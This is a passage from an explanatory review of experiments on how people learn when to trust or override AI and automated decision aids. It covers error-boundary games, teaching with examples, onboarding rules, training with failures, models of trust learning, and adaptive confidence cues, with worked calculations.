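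They tested this with a game on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid jobs. Workers watched objects pass along an assembly line while an AI called Marvin judged whether each was defective. Accepting Marvin's answer earned 4 cents if it was right and cost 16 cents if it was wrong. Workers could instead press a button for the correct answer, which earned nothing. They had no way to spot defects themselves, so they could make money only by learning when Marvin was wrong.

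In one version, Marvin was wrong about every small circle. One worker first learned to reject its answers on small red circles, then lost money on small blue ones and learned to reject those too. She made another mistake on a small red circle before working out that colour didn't matter. Most of her mistakes came in the first 45 or so rounds.

Workers earned less when the boundary combined two rules of this kind, and generally when the objects had more features. Their choices improved with practice if Marvin made mistakes only on objects that fitted the rule, even if not on all of them. When Marvin was wrong on 85% of the objects that fitted the rule and 15% of the rest, only about half the workers chose the best action, and practice hardly helped.

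The payments may partly explain that failure. Marvin was right on 85% of the objects outside the rule, so accepting its answers there earned an average of 0.85 × 4 − 0.15 × 16 = 1 cent, and a worker who always pressed the button lost little. Bansal and colleagues also dropped the lowest-scoring quarter of workers to remove careless ones, so people in general may learn even simple boundaries more slowly.

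They advise developers to consider a slightly less accurate model if people can predict its errors more easily. There is still little evidence on how much accuracy is worth giving up for this. *Navigating AI Errors* (2026), a conference paper, notes that few researchers have compared different patterns of AI error.

### Choosing examples to teach

Workers learned where Marvin failed by making costly mistakes. *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars* (Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag, 2021) proposed teaching people beforehand with a few well-chosen examples.

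Their method assumes that a person starts with some habit about when to defer to the AI, which means letting it answer for her. When she studies an example, she learns whether to defer on it and applies the lesson to all sufficiently similar cases. Elsewhere she keeps to her habit. A set of lessons, D, is a list of examples, each with a radius that marks how far the lesson reaches. The method looks for the set that minimises

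L(D) = Σ l(M(zᵢ, aᵢ; D), yᵢ)

Here M is the final answer the person would give on case i after studying D, based on what she sees (zᵢ) and the AI's output (aᵢ). The correct answer is yᵢ, and l is the loss from a wrong answer.

The algorithm starts with no lessons and adds them one at a time. At each step, it tries the available examples with different radii and keeps the example and radius that lower L most. The trainer can require most or all of the cases within a radius to call for the same decision. If all of them do, the algorithm achieves at least 63% (1 − 1/e) of the improvement from the best possible set of lessons. This guarantee applies only to people who learn in the way the method assumes.

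In simulations, the algorithm performed much worse without information about the person's own accuracy. After 30 lessons, the simulated learner's accuracy was 6.4 percentage points below the best achievable when the algorithm had that information, and 13.5 points below when it did not.

For their main experiment, Mozannar and colleagues had 150 Mechanical Turk workers answer questions about Wikipedia passages. They first examined one of the best models for this task but found only a few small regions where it tended to fail, so they simulated an AI that was always right on some of 11 topics and always wrong on the others. A real model's boundary is likely to be much less clean.

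Fifty workers studied nine examples chosen by the algorithm. For each one, they answered the question, found out whether they and the AI were right, saw two contrasting examples and some typical words from the region, and wrote down a lesson. Another 50 studied examples chosen by an older method. The remaining 50 had no training but, unlike the others, could see the AI's answer before deciding whether to use it.

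Workers given the new lessons scored 58.2 on a 100-point measure of how well their answers matched the correct ones. Workers without lessons, who could see the AI's answers, scored 57.6. Matching that group is mildly encouraging, but the comparison can't isolate the effect of teaching.

Of the 50 workers, 25 drew the right lessons, such as which topics the AI was bad at. Others wrote lessons that were irrelevant or too broad, such as that the AI was good at "people" when it was good at musicians. The first group scored 62.8, compared with 53.5 for the rest, though this may be because they read more carefully.

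People who knew the lesson also didn't always follow it, even though their notes stayed on the screen during the test. Workers with accurate lessons scored 53.4 on the questions they left to the AI. The AI scored 46.7 over all the questions, so choosing which ones to leave to it at random would have been only slightly worse.

### Finding regions and describing them

Half the workers couldn't put the lessons into words, so the next step was to write the lessons for them. *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding* (Mozannar, Lee and colleagues, 2023) automated this in four stages.

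1. Researchers record how people do the task alone and when they rely on the AI.
2. Software turns each case into a list of numbers, so that similar cases lie close together, and searches for regions where people should change their habits.
3. A language model describes each region in plain words.
4. People learn the regions in an onboarding session before they start work.

The second stage looks for the region N with the largest gain:

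G(N) = Σ [l(yᵢ, old answer) − l(yᵢ, new answer)], summed over the cases in N

The old answer is the one people would give out of habit, and the new answer is the one they would give by following one instruction throughout the region, either to use the AI or to ignore it. The region must not be too small or too large, and most of its cases should call for the same instruction. If people already ignore the AI in a region where it often fails, that region adds nothing to the gain.

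In the third stage, the language model receives 15 cases from inside the region and five from outside, and describes the region. The software then finds cases outside the region that fit the description well and cases inside that fit it badly, and prompts the language model for a better description. For a region of empty highways at night, the first description didn't include the lack of cars, because image captions mention cars only when they are present. Adding a busy city street as a counterexample led to a description of an "uncongested highway".

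In the onboarding session, people first read a summary of the AI's strengths and weaknesses. For each region, they try an example, learn whether they and the AI were right, and see the description, the recommended action and more examples. They then repeat the lessons they got wrong.

Mozannar and colleagues tested onboarding on two tasks, with 50 people in each condition. In one, people looked for traffic lights in 20 blurred road images with help from an image-recognition model. In the other, they answered 15 multiple-choice exam questions with help from GPT-3.5. The table also includes the earlier experiment on Wikipedia questions, which used a different scoring method.

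| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together, no lessons | Together, after lessons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia questions (score out of 100) | Not measured | 46.7 | 57.6 | 58.2 |
| Traffic lights | 78.5% | 79.0% | 77.2% | 82.6% |
| Exam questions | 52.8% | 72.9% | 75.0% | 74.4% |

Onboarding improved people's accuracy at spotting traffic lights by 5.4 percentage points (p = 0.042 after correction for multiple tests). People also used the AI's answer on 25.5% of images, compared with 16.5% without onboarding. The AI was about as accurate as they were, so using it more often at random wouldn't have helped. They may have chosen better when to use it, or the practice may have made them better at spotting traffic lights themselves.

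Another group practised with feedback on examples from regions that an older method had found, but never saw descriptions of the regions. They reached 80.4%, which wasn't significantly better than no onboarding. But the group with the full version scored only 2.2 points higher, with a standard error of about 1.9, so practice and feedback might account for much of the gain.

Onboarding made no difference on the exam questions. GPT-3.5 was 20 points more accurate than people working alone, so there were probably few questions where ignoring it would have helped. Mozannar and colleagues add that GPT-3.5's explanations often made clear that it had no good answer, so people may already have known when to doubt it.

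### Telling people how an AI behaves

Developers can also write their own descriptions of an AI's weak points and show each one when it applies. *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (Cabrera, Perer and Hong, 2023) tested this with 225 people on three tasks: spotting fake hotel reviews, classifying satellite images and identifying birds. On each task, about 25 people worked alone, 25 with an AI, and 25 with an AI plus descriptions.

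The AI was a mock-up that was right on 19 of 20 ordinary cases, but on only two of five cases in one weak group and one of five in another. For reviews, the weak groups were those with fewer than 50 words and those with more than three exclamation marks. The descriptions told people how accurate the AI was on the type of case described, or how often it confused two types.

People with the AI and descriptions did better than people working alone on reviews and birds, but not on satellite images, where people were already about 90% accurate. They weren't significantly more accurate overall than people with only the AI on any task. The descriptions helped most clearly with woodpeckers, one of the weak groups. People with only the AI did worse on woodpeckers than people working alone, and the descriptions prevented this loss.

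Descriptions didn't significantly improve accuracy on either group of reviews where the AI was weak. Cabrera and colleagues think people didn't know what to do when the AI was likely to be wrong. Yet each review was either genuine or fake, so where the AI was 20% accurate, people could have been right 80% of the time by always choosing the opposite of its answer. Trainers may need to tell people how to respond to a weakness as well as how severe it is.

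### Language models and the quality of the lessons

Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, investigated why onboarding had failed with GPT-3.5. They use two measures to decide whether a group of cases is worth teaching:

coverage = the model's errors in the group ÷ all the model's errors

error ratio = the model's errors in the group ÷ its correct answers in the group

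In the earlier invented example, the unusual cases contain 120 correct answers and 80 of the aid's 120 errors, so the ratio of errors to correct answers and the share of all errors covered are both 0.67. In real models, the weak points covered a smaller share of the errors. Stringham and colleagues sorted school mathematics problems by skill and looked for skills with an error ratio of at least 0.5, meaning that the model got at least a third of the problems wrong. GPT-3.5 had five such skills, which covered 37.6% of its errors. GPT-4o, a later model, had only one, which covered 11.2%.

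A better model can therefore be easier to learn about, but people may gain less from doing so. Someone who knew GPT-4o's one weak skill perfectly would still have no warning of most of its errors. Both models are now old, and newer ones may fail in different places. A trainer can't easily look these up. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026) points out that research on such failures is fragmented, which makes common patterns harder to notice.

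Stringham and colleagues also tested whether automatic methods could find known weak points. They scored each description from 1 to 5 for how well it matched the known weak point; descriptions scoring 3 often left out something important. Mozannar and colleagues' method averaged between 2.4 and 3.1 across seven combinations of model and test. A simpler method, giving GPT-4o all the questions a model had got wrong and asking what they had in common, averaged between 2.9 and 4.5.

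Inaccurate regions could cause the same trouble before anyone describes them. When Mozannar and colleagues planted regions in simulated data, their method recovered them only slightly better than chance, scoring between 0.02 and 0.17 on an index where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match.

Even so, the lessons seemed to help people predict GPT-3.5's failures. Stringham and colleagues asked 20 people, mostly doctoral students in language technology and their friends, whether they would use GPT-3.5 for each of 20 exam questions. The participants then studied the descriptions from the earlier onboarding experiment and judged the same questions again. Eighteen of them improved. The study had no control group, so some of the improvement may have come from seeing the questions twice.

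The average also obscures large drops in some subjects. Participants' accuracy in predicting failures rose from 60% to 92% on elementary mathematics, but fell from 64% to 12% on moral scenarios and from 50% to 8% on machine learning. They seem to have applied descriptions to questions that the descriptions didn't fit. Marvin's users also generalised too far, but they lost money when they did and could correct themselves, whereas people who learn a rule in a classroom may not find out that they are misapplying it.

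### Remembering rules and replacing them

It is unclear how many rules people can retain. The Wikipedia experiment used nine lessons and the exam-question experiment used seven, but neither compared longer and shorter lists. Cabrera and colleagues showed each description when it applied, so people didn't have to remember it. Stringham and colleagues suggest that learning one weak point would be less of a burden than learning five, but they didn't test this on people.

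People also have to unlearn rules when developers update the model. At least four of GPT-3.5's five weak skills in mathematics no longer met the threshold for weakness in GPT-4o, so people who kept avoiding the newer model on those skills might have missed correct answers.

An update can make the model better but joint results worse, as Bansal and colleagues report from their earlier experiment. The observer in the invented example gets 91% of cases right by overriding the aid on unusual cases. Suppose an update raises the aid's accuracy on unusual cases from 60% to 95% but lowers it on routine ones from 95% to 92%. The aid's overall accuracy rises from 88% to 92.6%. If she still overrides it on unusual cases, joint accuracy falls to 88.6%, because the aid makes more errors on the routine cases, where she trusts it, and she gets no benefit from its improvement on the unusual ones.

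Bansal and colleagues recommend training updated models to avoid new errors on cases where users have learned to trust the old version. In the example, this would keep joint accuracy at 91%, but the observer would need a new rule to benefit from the improvement on unusual cases. Cabrera and colleagues suggest releasing new descriptions with each update.

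## Practice, feedback and experience of the machine's errors

The workers in Bansal and colleagues' game had no trainer and learned where Marvin failed by losing money on its mistakes. Letting people find the pattern themselves has advantages over naming a cue. The trainer doesn't need to know where the machine is weak, and people who keep learning may notice when an update changes where it fails. But they can learn only from errors they see and recognise as errors.

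### How remembered cases shape an estimate

In *Cognitive Mechanisms for Calibrating Trust and Reliance on Automation*, Blaha, Lebiere and colleagues built a model of this kind of learning and compared it with the decisions of 16 people. Each person searched aerial images for a target 572 times, choosing before each search whether to get a directional arrow from an automated assistant or a commander. The assistant's arrow appeared at once but was right on only 70% of trials, while the commander's was always right but took five seconds to appear.

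The screen also showed the age of the assistant's data, the number of sensors that supplied it, or both. The assistant failed if its data came from a single sensor or was more than 24 hours old. Participants could learn this from experience, because a wrong arrow disappeared when they reached the place it pointed to.

The model is an example of instance-based learning. Each trial leaves a memory of the cues, the choice and the outcome, and a person judges a new trial by recalling similar ones. How easily memory i comes to mind depends on its activation:

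A_i = ln(Σ t_j^(−d)) + noise

Here t_j is the time since each occurrence of the remembered event, and d is the rate of forgetting, set at 0.5. Repeating an experience adds a term to the sum and strengthens the memory. The model then marks down memories that differ from the present case:

M_i = A_i + m·Σ s_k

The term s_k compares the two cases on cue k. It is 0 if they match and −1 if they are as different as possible. The mismatch penalty m, normally 1, sets how much such differences matter. The next step turns the scores into weights that add up to 1:

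w_i = e^(M_i/τ) / Σ e^(M_j/τ)

A lower τ puts more of the weight on the best matches. The estimate V minimises Σ w_i(V − V_i)², where V_i are the remembered outcomes, so V is their weighted average. If a success counts as 1 and a failure as 0, V is the expected chance of success. The model estimates search times in the same way and picks the helper with the shorter estimated time.

Suppose a woman has used the assistant three times. It worked 16 minutes ago with data two hours old, failed four minutes ago with data 30 hours old, and worked one minute ago with data nine hours old. Now it fails again with data 30 hours old. The table gives the chance of success she expects just before this failure and one minute after it. To keep the arithmetic simple, the calculation leaves out noise, sets τ to 1 and uses data age as the only cue, on a scale from 1 to 36 hours.

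| Age of data in the next case | Mismatch penalty | Before the failure | After the failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 hours | 1 | 57% | 26% |
| 2 hours | 1 | 83% | 56% |
| 30 hours | 3 | 27% | 9% |
| 2 hours | 3 | 95% | 83% |

With the normal penalty, a failure on old data lowers her trust on fresh data almost as much as on old data. Tripling the penalty can represent emphasis on data age, because memories of cases with a different data age then count for less. Her estimates for old and fresh data end up 74 points apart instead of 30. On this account, emphasis and experience can work together, because a person who attends to the right cue learns more from each failure.

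### What the model gets right and what it predicts

When both cues were visible, the simulated people chose between the helpers about as well as the real ones. With only one cue, they were worse than real people at choosing when to call the commander. Blaha and colleagues suggest that the real participants may have carried knowledge from one version of the display to the next, since each of them used every version.

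*Adaptive Cognitive Mechanisms to Maintain Calibrated Trust and Reliance in Automation* (Lebiere, Blaha and colleagues, 2021) reports that both real and simulated people overestimated the assistant's reliability. People rated it at 74% or 75% after working with one cue and at 80% or 82% after working with both, although the true figure was always 70%.

The likely reason is that people who can see both cues avoid the assistant when it is about to fail, so they see fewer failures. In the simulations with both cues, the assistant was right on 82% of the trials on which it was chosen, close to the simulated estimates of its overall reliability (80% and 81%). Deciding well when to use a machine can therefore lead people to misjudge its average reliability. A trainer who tested people only on their estimates of that average would score the better-informed group lower.

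Lebiere and colleagues then used the model to predict the effects of transparency, meaning how much the screen reveals about the assistant's data. With both cues visible, 81% of the simulated calls to the commander came on trials where the assistant would have failed. With one cue, just under half did. The model also predicts that people who start with both cues and then lose one will do better than people who only ever had one. They should place 65% of their calls well if they keep the age of the data and 74% if they keep the number of sensors. Gaining a second cue later should reduce performance slightly at first, because memories from the one-cue display interfere with the new ones.

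If this is right, trainers should start people on the fuller display. Nobody had tested the prediction about order on people, but Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024) found in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* that people used a 75%-reliable aid more accurately when it displayed more of its reasoning.

Lebiere and colleagues' simulations also predict that people call the commander more often when the assistant's failures come early. The researchers added enough failures to cut the assistant's reliability from 70% to about 63%. With both cues visible, the simulated people called the commander on 19% of trials before the change, 27% when the extra failures were spread evenly, and 34% when the same number came in the first third of the session. Failures in the middle third had much the same effect as evenly spread ones, so early failures had a larger effect because they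 came before trust had formed.

### Feedback, practice and a hint

People may take early failures more calmly if they know what to expect. Liang, Sloane and colleagues (2022), in *Adapting to the algorithm*, told students that an algorithm was right 70% of the time and studied what helped them use it well. In most of the experiments, students judged whether a cloud of dots was drifting left or right. On their own they got about 95% of the easy displays right and about 52% of the hard ones, little better than guessing, while the algorithm got 70% of each right.

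The difficulty of a display therefore predicted the students' errors very well but did not predict the algorithm's, so the best plan was to follow the algorithm on every hard display and ignore it on the easy ones.

In the first experiment, 55 students classified mammograms and another 32 judged dots, and an algorithm's recommendation appeared automatically on some trials. The recommendation raised accuracy by 13 percentage points on hard mammograms and by four on hard dot displays. But both groups got only about 60% of these hard cases right, when always agreeing with the algorithm would have given them 70%.

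In the later experiments, students had to request a recommendation, which took one second to load. The second experiment, with 162 students, varied their practice and whether they saw their scores after each block of 80 trials. The third, with 65 students, gave everyone practice on hard displays and showed them the algorithm's scores beside their own. About half of these students also got a hint that using the algorithm on hard displays could bring them to 70%. After each block, they saw a reminder of this strategy and how much better or worse they would have done on the hard displays if they had always followed it.

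| Group | Requests on hard displays | Requests on easy displays |
|---|---|---|
| Practised on easy displays only | 30% | 8% |
| Practised on easy and hard displays | 40% | 8% |
| Hard practice and both sets of scores | 47% | 11% |
| The same, plus the hint | 56% | 17% |

Practice on hard displays made students request more help, but only where they needed it. They didn't get better at seeing the motion, so the practice probably worked by showing them how badly they did alone.

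Scores after each block were less helpful. They had no overall effect in the second experiment, but they lowered requests from 24% of all trials to 15% among students who had practised only on easy displays. Liang and colleagues suggest that these students used the scores to follow their own progress. The scores covered only the student's performance, so nothing on the screen prompted a comparison with the algorithm.

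The hint made no statistically significant difference to requests (p = 0.19) or accuracy. The study was too small to rule out a modest effect, but such an effect would have improved accuracy only slightly. Nine more requests per 100 hard displays, each raising the chance of a right answer from 52% to 70%, would add 1.6 points to accuracy on those displays. The hint group scored two points higher (65% against 63%).

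The hint seemed to help on one measure. Twenty-five students in each group earned a bonus by getting more than 65% of the hard displays right in at least two of the six blocks. Among them, students with the hint exceeded 65% in an average of 4.2 blocks, compared with 3.3 for those without it. Liang and colleagues think students without the hint may have spent longer testing their own ideas. The researchers didn't plan this comparison in advance, and it leaves out everyone who missed the bonus.

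These experiments come closest to comparing experience with explicit guidance, but they don't test one against the other. Everyone knew the algorithm's accuracy from the start. The students given the hint also got reminders, but they had the same practice and saw the same kinds of scores as those without it. The third experiment suggests only that a hint, even with reminders, adds little to what people can work out from good feedback. Students who had been told the best plan still answered 44% of the hard displays alone. Some said that they wanted to compete with the algorithm or that they saw its help as a crutch, and more information about its accuracy would not change that.

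Liang and colleagues looked at 73 students who had requested help on at least one easy display in the first 20 trials, where they could see if the algorithm was wrong. Even those who had seen only mistakes went on to use it for hard displays, contrary to what the model of remembered cases would suggest. Knowing in advance that the algorithm would be wrong 30% of the time may have kept early mistakes from putting them off, but there was no comparison group without this information.

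### Meeting failures in training

A trainer can also arrange for the machine to fail during practice. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey tested this on 23 engineering students who looked after a spacecraft's simulated life-support system. An automated aid raised an alarm when something broke, diagnosed the fault and listed the repairs. The trainers warned all the students that the aid might fail. For about half of them, it missed two of the ten faults in training.

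All the students then worked for 100 minutes, during which 14 faults occurred. The aid missed the tenth and thirteenth and misdiagnosed the last.

| Measure | Only warned | Warned and had met missed faults |
|---|---|---|
| Checks per minute while all seemed well | 14.4 | 19.1 |
| Overlooked the first missed fault | 80% | 18% |
| Overlooked the second missed fault | 22% | 18% |

A warning alone did little to keep people watching, and experiencing one real failure did far more. Most of the students who had only been warned overlooked the first fault the machine missed, then caught the second. The percentages are based on about ten people in each group, but the difference between groups at the first missed fault is unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.01).

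The effect was limited to the kind of failure students had experienced. Those who had encountered missed faults checked the aid's diagnoses no more carefully than the other students, and both groups looked at about 60% of the readings needed to verify a diagnosis. When the aid finally gave a wrong diagnosis, 74% of all the students ordered the wrong repair, with almost equal proportions in the two groups.

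An earlier experiment from the same laboratory had produced the opposite pattern. People who saw wrong diagnoses in training checked later diagnoses more thoroughly, but they didn't watch the system more closely when the alarm was silent.

Bahner and colleagues see this as good news about trust, because people evidently judged the aid's alarm and its diagnoses separately. It also means that trainees need to experience failures of every function, because trainers can't count on failures of one to make people wary of the others.

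People can also inspect the evidence and still make a bad decision. About a fifth of the students who ordered the wrong repair had looked at every reading that showed the diagnosis was false. They needed help interpreting the readings, which experience of a failing alarm could hardly provide.

### A week later

Lessons from failures may also fade. In another process-control simulation, 45 people in three groups trained for three and a half hours. One group's automation was fully reliable, another's sometimes misdiagnosed faults, and the third's sometimes missed them. A week later, all three groups met both kinds of failure in a three-hour test. The group whose automation had missed faults in training was very prone to follow a wrong diagnosis, as Bahner and colleagues' students had been. The groups' levels of trust differed after training, but these differences disappeared during the test.

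In a related experiment, forty people trained for three hours with an automated system that was right either every time or half the time, then took a test with one that was right either every time or 60% of the time. Performance and self-confidence were lower when the system was unreliable in the test, but its reliability in training made little difference to performance or complacency.

Both results are consistent with people giving the most weight to recent cases. This tendency helps when a machine has changed since training, because people soon revise their old impression of it. But it is a problem for a trainer who wants people to remember a rare failure through months when the machine works well.

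*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a review of earlier research, concludes that simple practice can't overcome complacency, and that neither training nor instructions can prevent automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine even when it is wrong. Bahner and colleagues' students did better than this conclusion suggests with the kind of failure they had already experienced, but not with the other kind. The review also finds that complacency arises when manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention, so practice under a light workload may poorly predict what people will do later.

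### How closely people track reliability

Even with constant feedback, people's estimates lag behind the machine. A standard model of learning, the delta rule, describes how an estimate r changes after each result:

new r = r + α(result − r)

The result is 1 if the machine was right and 0 if it was wrong. With a learning rate α of 0.1, a person's expectation of 80% reliability falls to 72% after an error or rises to 82% after a success. People with a high learning rate notice real changes in reliability quickly but overreact to chance, while those with a low rate notice changes more slowly but overreact less.

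In three experiments, 240 students classified ships with an automated adviser and estimated its reliability after every decision. Their estimates followed real changes in reliability but didn't fully catch up, and the latest result strongly influenced them. A delta rule with two learning rates described the estimates best overall, with a slow rate for normal use and a fast one for when recent results differed sharply from what people expected. But people varied considerably, and other models fitted many of them better. Yu et al. (2019) report closer agreement, with users' trust approaching a decision aid's accuracy after a series of interactions.

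A person who follows the delta rule keeps a single running estimate and forgets the individual cases. That may give her good calibration on average, but no resolution. To learn which answers to doubt, she also has to connect the errors with features of the cases, as people do in the instance-based model.

### When errors teach too little

The machines in these experiments failed often, and people usually found out straight away. People learn much more slowly when a machine fails less often. In the running example, where the aid is right on 60% of unusual cases, an observer would need about 92 unusual cases to estimate that figure to within ten percentage points (with 95% confidence). Unusual cases make up a fifth of the total, so she would have to work through about 460 cases and learn the right answer to every unusual one. She would also have to notice that the aid did worse on unusual cases,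 which a trainer who knew this could simply tell her.

People also check a machine less when it is usually right, which makes them less likely to notice an error. *Effects of machine learning errors on human decision-making* describes an experiment in which software drew boxes around target letters in an image. As the boxes became more accurate, people more often accepted a box drawn around the wrong letter.

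*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, inexperienced readers' accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8%, and very experienced readers' fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. Every reader had the same error-free start, so the study can't show how much that start contributed to the fall in accuracy. But the readers could have judged each image for themselves, and many evidently didn't treat the wrong suggestions as errors to learn from.

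A warning may make errors easier to spot. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, 93% of people who had been told that an AI could make mistakes said afterwards that they had noticed some, compared with 82% of those who hadn't been told. Among people who noticed errors, the two groups gave similar estimates of how common the errors were (24% and 21%). A general warning did little by itself for Bahner and colleagues' students, but it could still help prepare people to learn from experience.

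Gradual decline is harder to detect than a single bad answer. *Psychometric Characterization of Silent Reliability Degradation Detection in Automated Decision Aids* deals with aids that lose five or ten percentage points of reliability without any alert. Even someone who kept a perfect record of the aid's errors would struggle to detect the smaller loss. An aid that falls from 90% to 85% reliability averages three errors in 20 cases instead of two, but about 40% of the time it will make two or fewer. Over 100 cases, the average rises from 10 errors to 15, but an unchanged aid would still make 15 or more about 7% of the time.

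People can also stop learning from experience because they have learned to avoid the machine. In Blaha and colleagues' task, a person who called the commander didn't see whether the assistant would have been right. Similarly, an observer who works out unusual cases herself, without looking at the aid's answers, doesn't see whether it would have been right. If an update makes the aid better at those cases, she won't learn this from experience and will go on overriding it. To find out, she would have to keep comparing some of its answers with the outcomes, even on cases where she no longer relies on it.

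## Cues that the machine displays during the task

A display can show an aid's chance of being right beside each case. People see this cue as they decide, so they don't have to remember a lesson or work out which cases it covers. If an update improves the aid, the displayed chance can rise to reflect it. A display can also show things that training can't teach people to see, such as how many sensors are working. But the machine has to estimate its own chance of failure, and the cue is only as valid as that estimate.

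### Detecting overtrust from people's choices

A display can also respond to what people do. In *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration*, Kazuo Okamura and Seiji Yamada propose showing a warning only when someone seems to trust a machine too much or too little. Their method uses four probabilities.

- P_auto is the chance that the machine will do the task correctly.
- P_trust is the person's estimate of P_auto.
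- P_man is the chance that the person will do the task correctly by hand.
- P̂_man is the person's estimate of P_man.

Overtrust would normally mean that P_trust is greater than P_auto, but software can't observe P_trust. The method therefore counts people as overtrusting the machine if

P_trust > P̂_man and P_man > P_auto

and as undertrusting it if both inequalities point the other way. A person's choice reveals how P_trust compares with P̂_man, since someone who hands over a task presumably expects the machine to do it better. Designers have to estimate how P_man compares with P_auto, using sensor data about current conditions and records of how well people do the task.

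This test detects when people choose the worse option, rather than when their trust is inaccurate. It would miss the observer who undertrusted the aid by 15 points on every case, because he still chose the better option each time. Suppose a woman correctly expects an aid to be right on 60% of unusual cases but thinks she would get only 55% right herself, when she would really get 75%. Her use of the aid would count as overtrust under this test, although her mistake is about her own ability.

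People may also use a machine to save effort. To allow for this, Okamura and Yamada (2020), in *Calibrating Trust in Autonomous Systems in a Dynamic Environment*, suggest comparing the expected utility of each choice instead of its chance of success:

EU(x) = U_s(x)·P(x) + U_f(x)·(1 − P(x))

Here x is either the machine or the person, P(x) is the chance of success, and U_s and U_f are the values of success and failure. Suppose a right answer earns 10 points, a wrong one loses 10, and doing the task by hand takes effort equivalent to 4 points, whatever the result. If the woman uses the aid, which has a 60% chance of success, the expected value is 10 × 0.6 − 10 × 0.4 = 2 points. If she does the task herself, with a 75% chance of success, it is 6 × 0.75 − 14 × 0.25 = 1 point. She is right to use the aid, and a warning would only be a nuisance.

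### A drone in a thunderstorm

The two researchers tested their warnings in an online simulator, where a drone photographed roads to find potholes. At each checkpoint, participants chose whether to inspect the picture themselves or leave it to the drone's software. They knew that people got about 75% right on average, and that the software was very reliable but could vary with the weather. The software was right 90% of the time at the first six checkpoints. Then a thunderstorm began and its accuracy fell to 50%. An indicator on the screen showed the software's reliability throughout.

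A cue appeared if a participant chose the software during the storm and had also chosen it at at least one of the previous two checkpoints. Different groups saw different cues, and a control group saw none. The results cover the 116 people who inspected at least 15 checkpoints in time. They exclude another 78 who flew the drone off course and inspected fewer in time.

| Cue | Inspected by hand, good weather | Inspected by hand, storm | Correct reports, storm |
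|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15% | 22% | 60% |
| Red warning triangle | 11% | 37% | 62% |
| Cartoon drone with expressive eyes | 20% | 37% | 62% |
| Falling tone | 20% | 42% | 65% |
| "This choice might not be a good idea" | 17% | 63% | 72% |

People who saw no cue mostly kept using the software through a storm, even though they could see and hear the storm and the display showed that the software's reliability was low. The written warning changed behaviour most. People who saw it were also better than the control group at telling roads with potholes from roads without (d′ of 0.92 against 0.38), although the differences in accuracy between the five groups weren't statistically significant (p = 0.18).

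Doing more inspections by hand could account for the whole improvement. People's own inspections were right about 88% of the time in the storm. Someone who did 22% of the inspections by hand and left the rest to the software would get about 58% right overall, and someone who did 63% by hand would get about 74% right. Both figures are close to the observed results. The written warning is practically an instruction to switch, so people could have followed it without forming any view of the software. And because the weather never cleared, someone who had permanently stopped using the software would have done just as well.

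The follow-up experiment dealt with this last problem by changing the weather twice. Seventy people inspected eight checkpoints in each period, and about half saw the written warning whenever the method detected overtrust or undertrust.

| Order of weather and cue | First period | Second period | Third period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good, storm, good: no cue | 23% by hand | 28% | 26% |
| Good, storm, good: warning | 19% | 50% | 22% |
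| Storm, good, storm: no cue | 46% | 32% | 63% |
| Storm, good, storm: warning | 45% | 22% | 71% |

People who saw the warning in a storm went back to using the software when the weather cleared, so the warning hadn't just made them avoid the software. But people who started in a storm had largely adjusted by the third period even without a warning, so warnings may mainly speed up what people would learn from experience. Okamura and Yamada tested whether each group changed over time but not whether groups with and without warnings differed, and each group had only 14 to 21 people.

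### Confidence on every case

People sometimes pay attention to a display that is always on. McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, had 30 instructor pilots each fly 28 approaches in a simulator with an aid that helped them detect and deal with ice on the aircraft. Half the pilots knew only the aid's overall reliability. The others saw a continually updated display of its confidence, meaning its estimate of how likely it was to be right.

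Pilots with the confidence display had significantly fewer stalls caused by ice and estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely. They were also more likely to reverse their first response to the ice if that response wasn't working. They had 28 approaches to learn what the display meant, whereas the drone's storm lasted only a few checkpoints.

Tatasciore and colleagues found no such benefit with 131 students, who chose between two uncrewed vehicles for each of 200 missions. An aid recommended one of the vehicles and was right 75% of the time. For about half the students, the screen also described the aid as "highly confident" (right 90% of the time) or "somewhat confident" (right 60% of the time). Students who saw these labels were no better at telling good recommendations from bad than those who did not (d′ of 1.98 against 1.99).

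Participants paid attention to the confidence labels, which changed their response bias from one mission to the next. When the aid was highly confident, they accepted more of its correct recommendations (91% against 87%) but rejected fewer of its wrong ones (64% against 74%).

Changing one's bias in this way is sensible, and signal detection theory gives the best setting. If p is the chance that the advice is right, the most accurate policy is

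c = −ln(p / (1 − p)) / d′

so people should lean further towards accepting as p rises. The gain depends on how much p varies. Take someone with a d′ of 1.9, close to what the students achieved. If she knows only that the aid is right 75% of the time, the best she can do is 86.4% accuracy. If she knows which recommendations have a 90% chance of being right and which have 60%, she can reach 88.0%. Even a perfect user of the labels would therefore have gained less than two points.

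The pilots' display was much more informative. As Tatasciore and colleagues point out, the icing aid was right on 89% of trials when its confidence was high and on only 25% when it was low. If the two levels were equally common, the same calculation gives a gain of six points, from 83.2% to 89.2%. Many of the pilots rejected all low-confidence advice, which worked well because most of it was wrong. This strategy would have helped the students much less, because their aid was right more than half the time even when it was only somewhat confident.

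### Showing confidence only when it should help

A constant stream of cues can be annoying, particularly if a robot speaks them aloud. Fukuchi and Yamada (2023), in *Selectively Providing Reliance Calibration Cues With Reliance Prediction*, developed a program called Pred-RC that decides when to show an AI's confidence. It predicts how likely a person is to use the AI with the cue (r_with) and without it (r_without), based on that person's earlier choices and what happened. It then compares both with the AI's chance of success, p, and shows the cue if

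|r_without − p| − |r_with − p| > threshold

On one image, the AI had an 85.4% chance of success. The program predicted a 34.9% chance that the participant would use the AI without the cue and a 65.7% chance with it. Showing the cue would narrow the gap between the AI's chance of success and the predicted chance of use from 50.5 points to 19.7, so the program showed the cue. The participant chose the AI, which was right.

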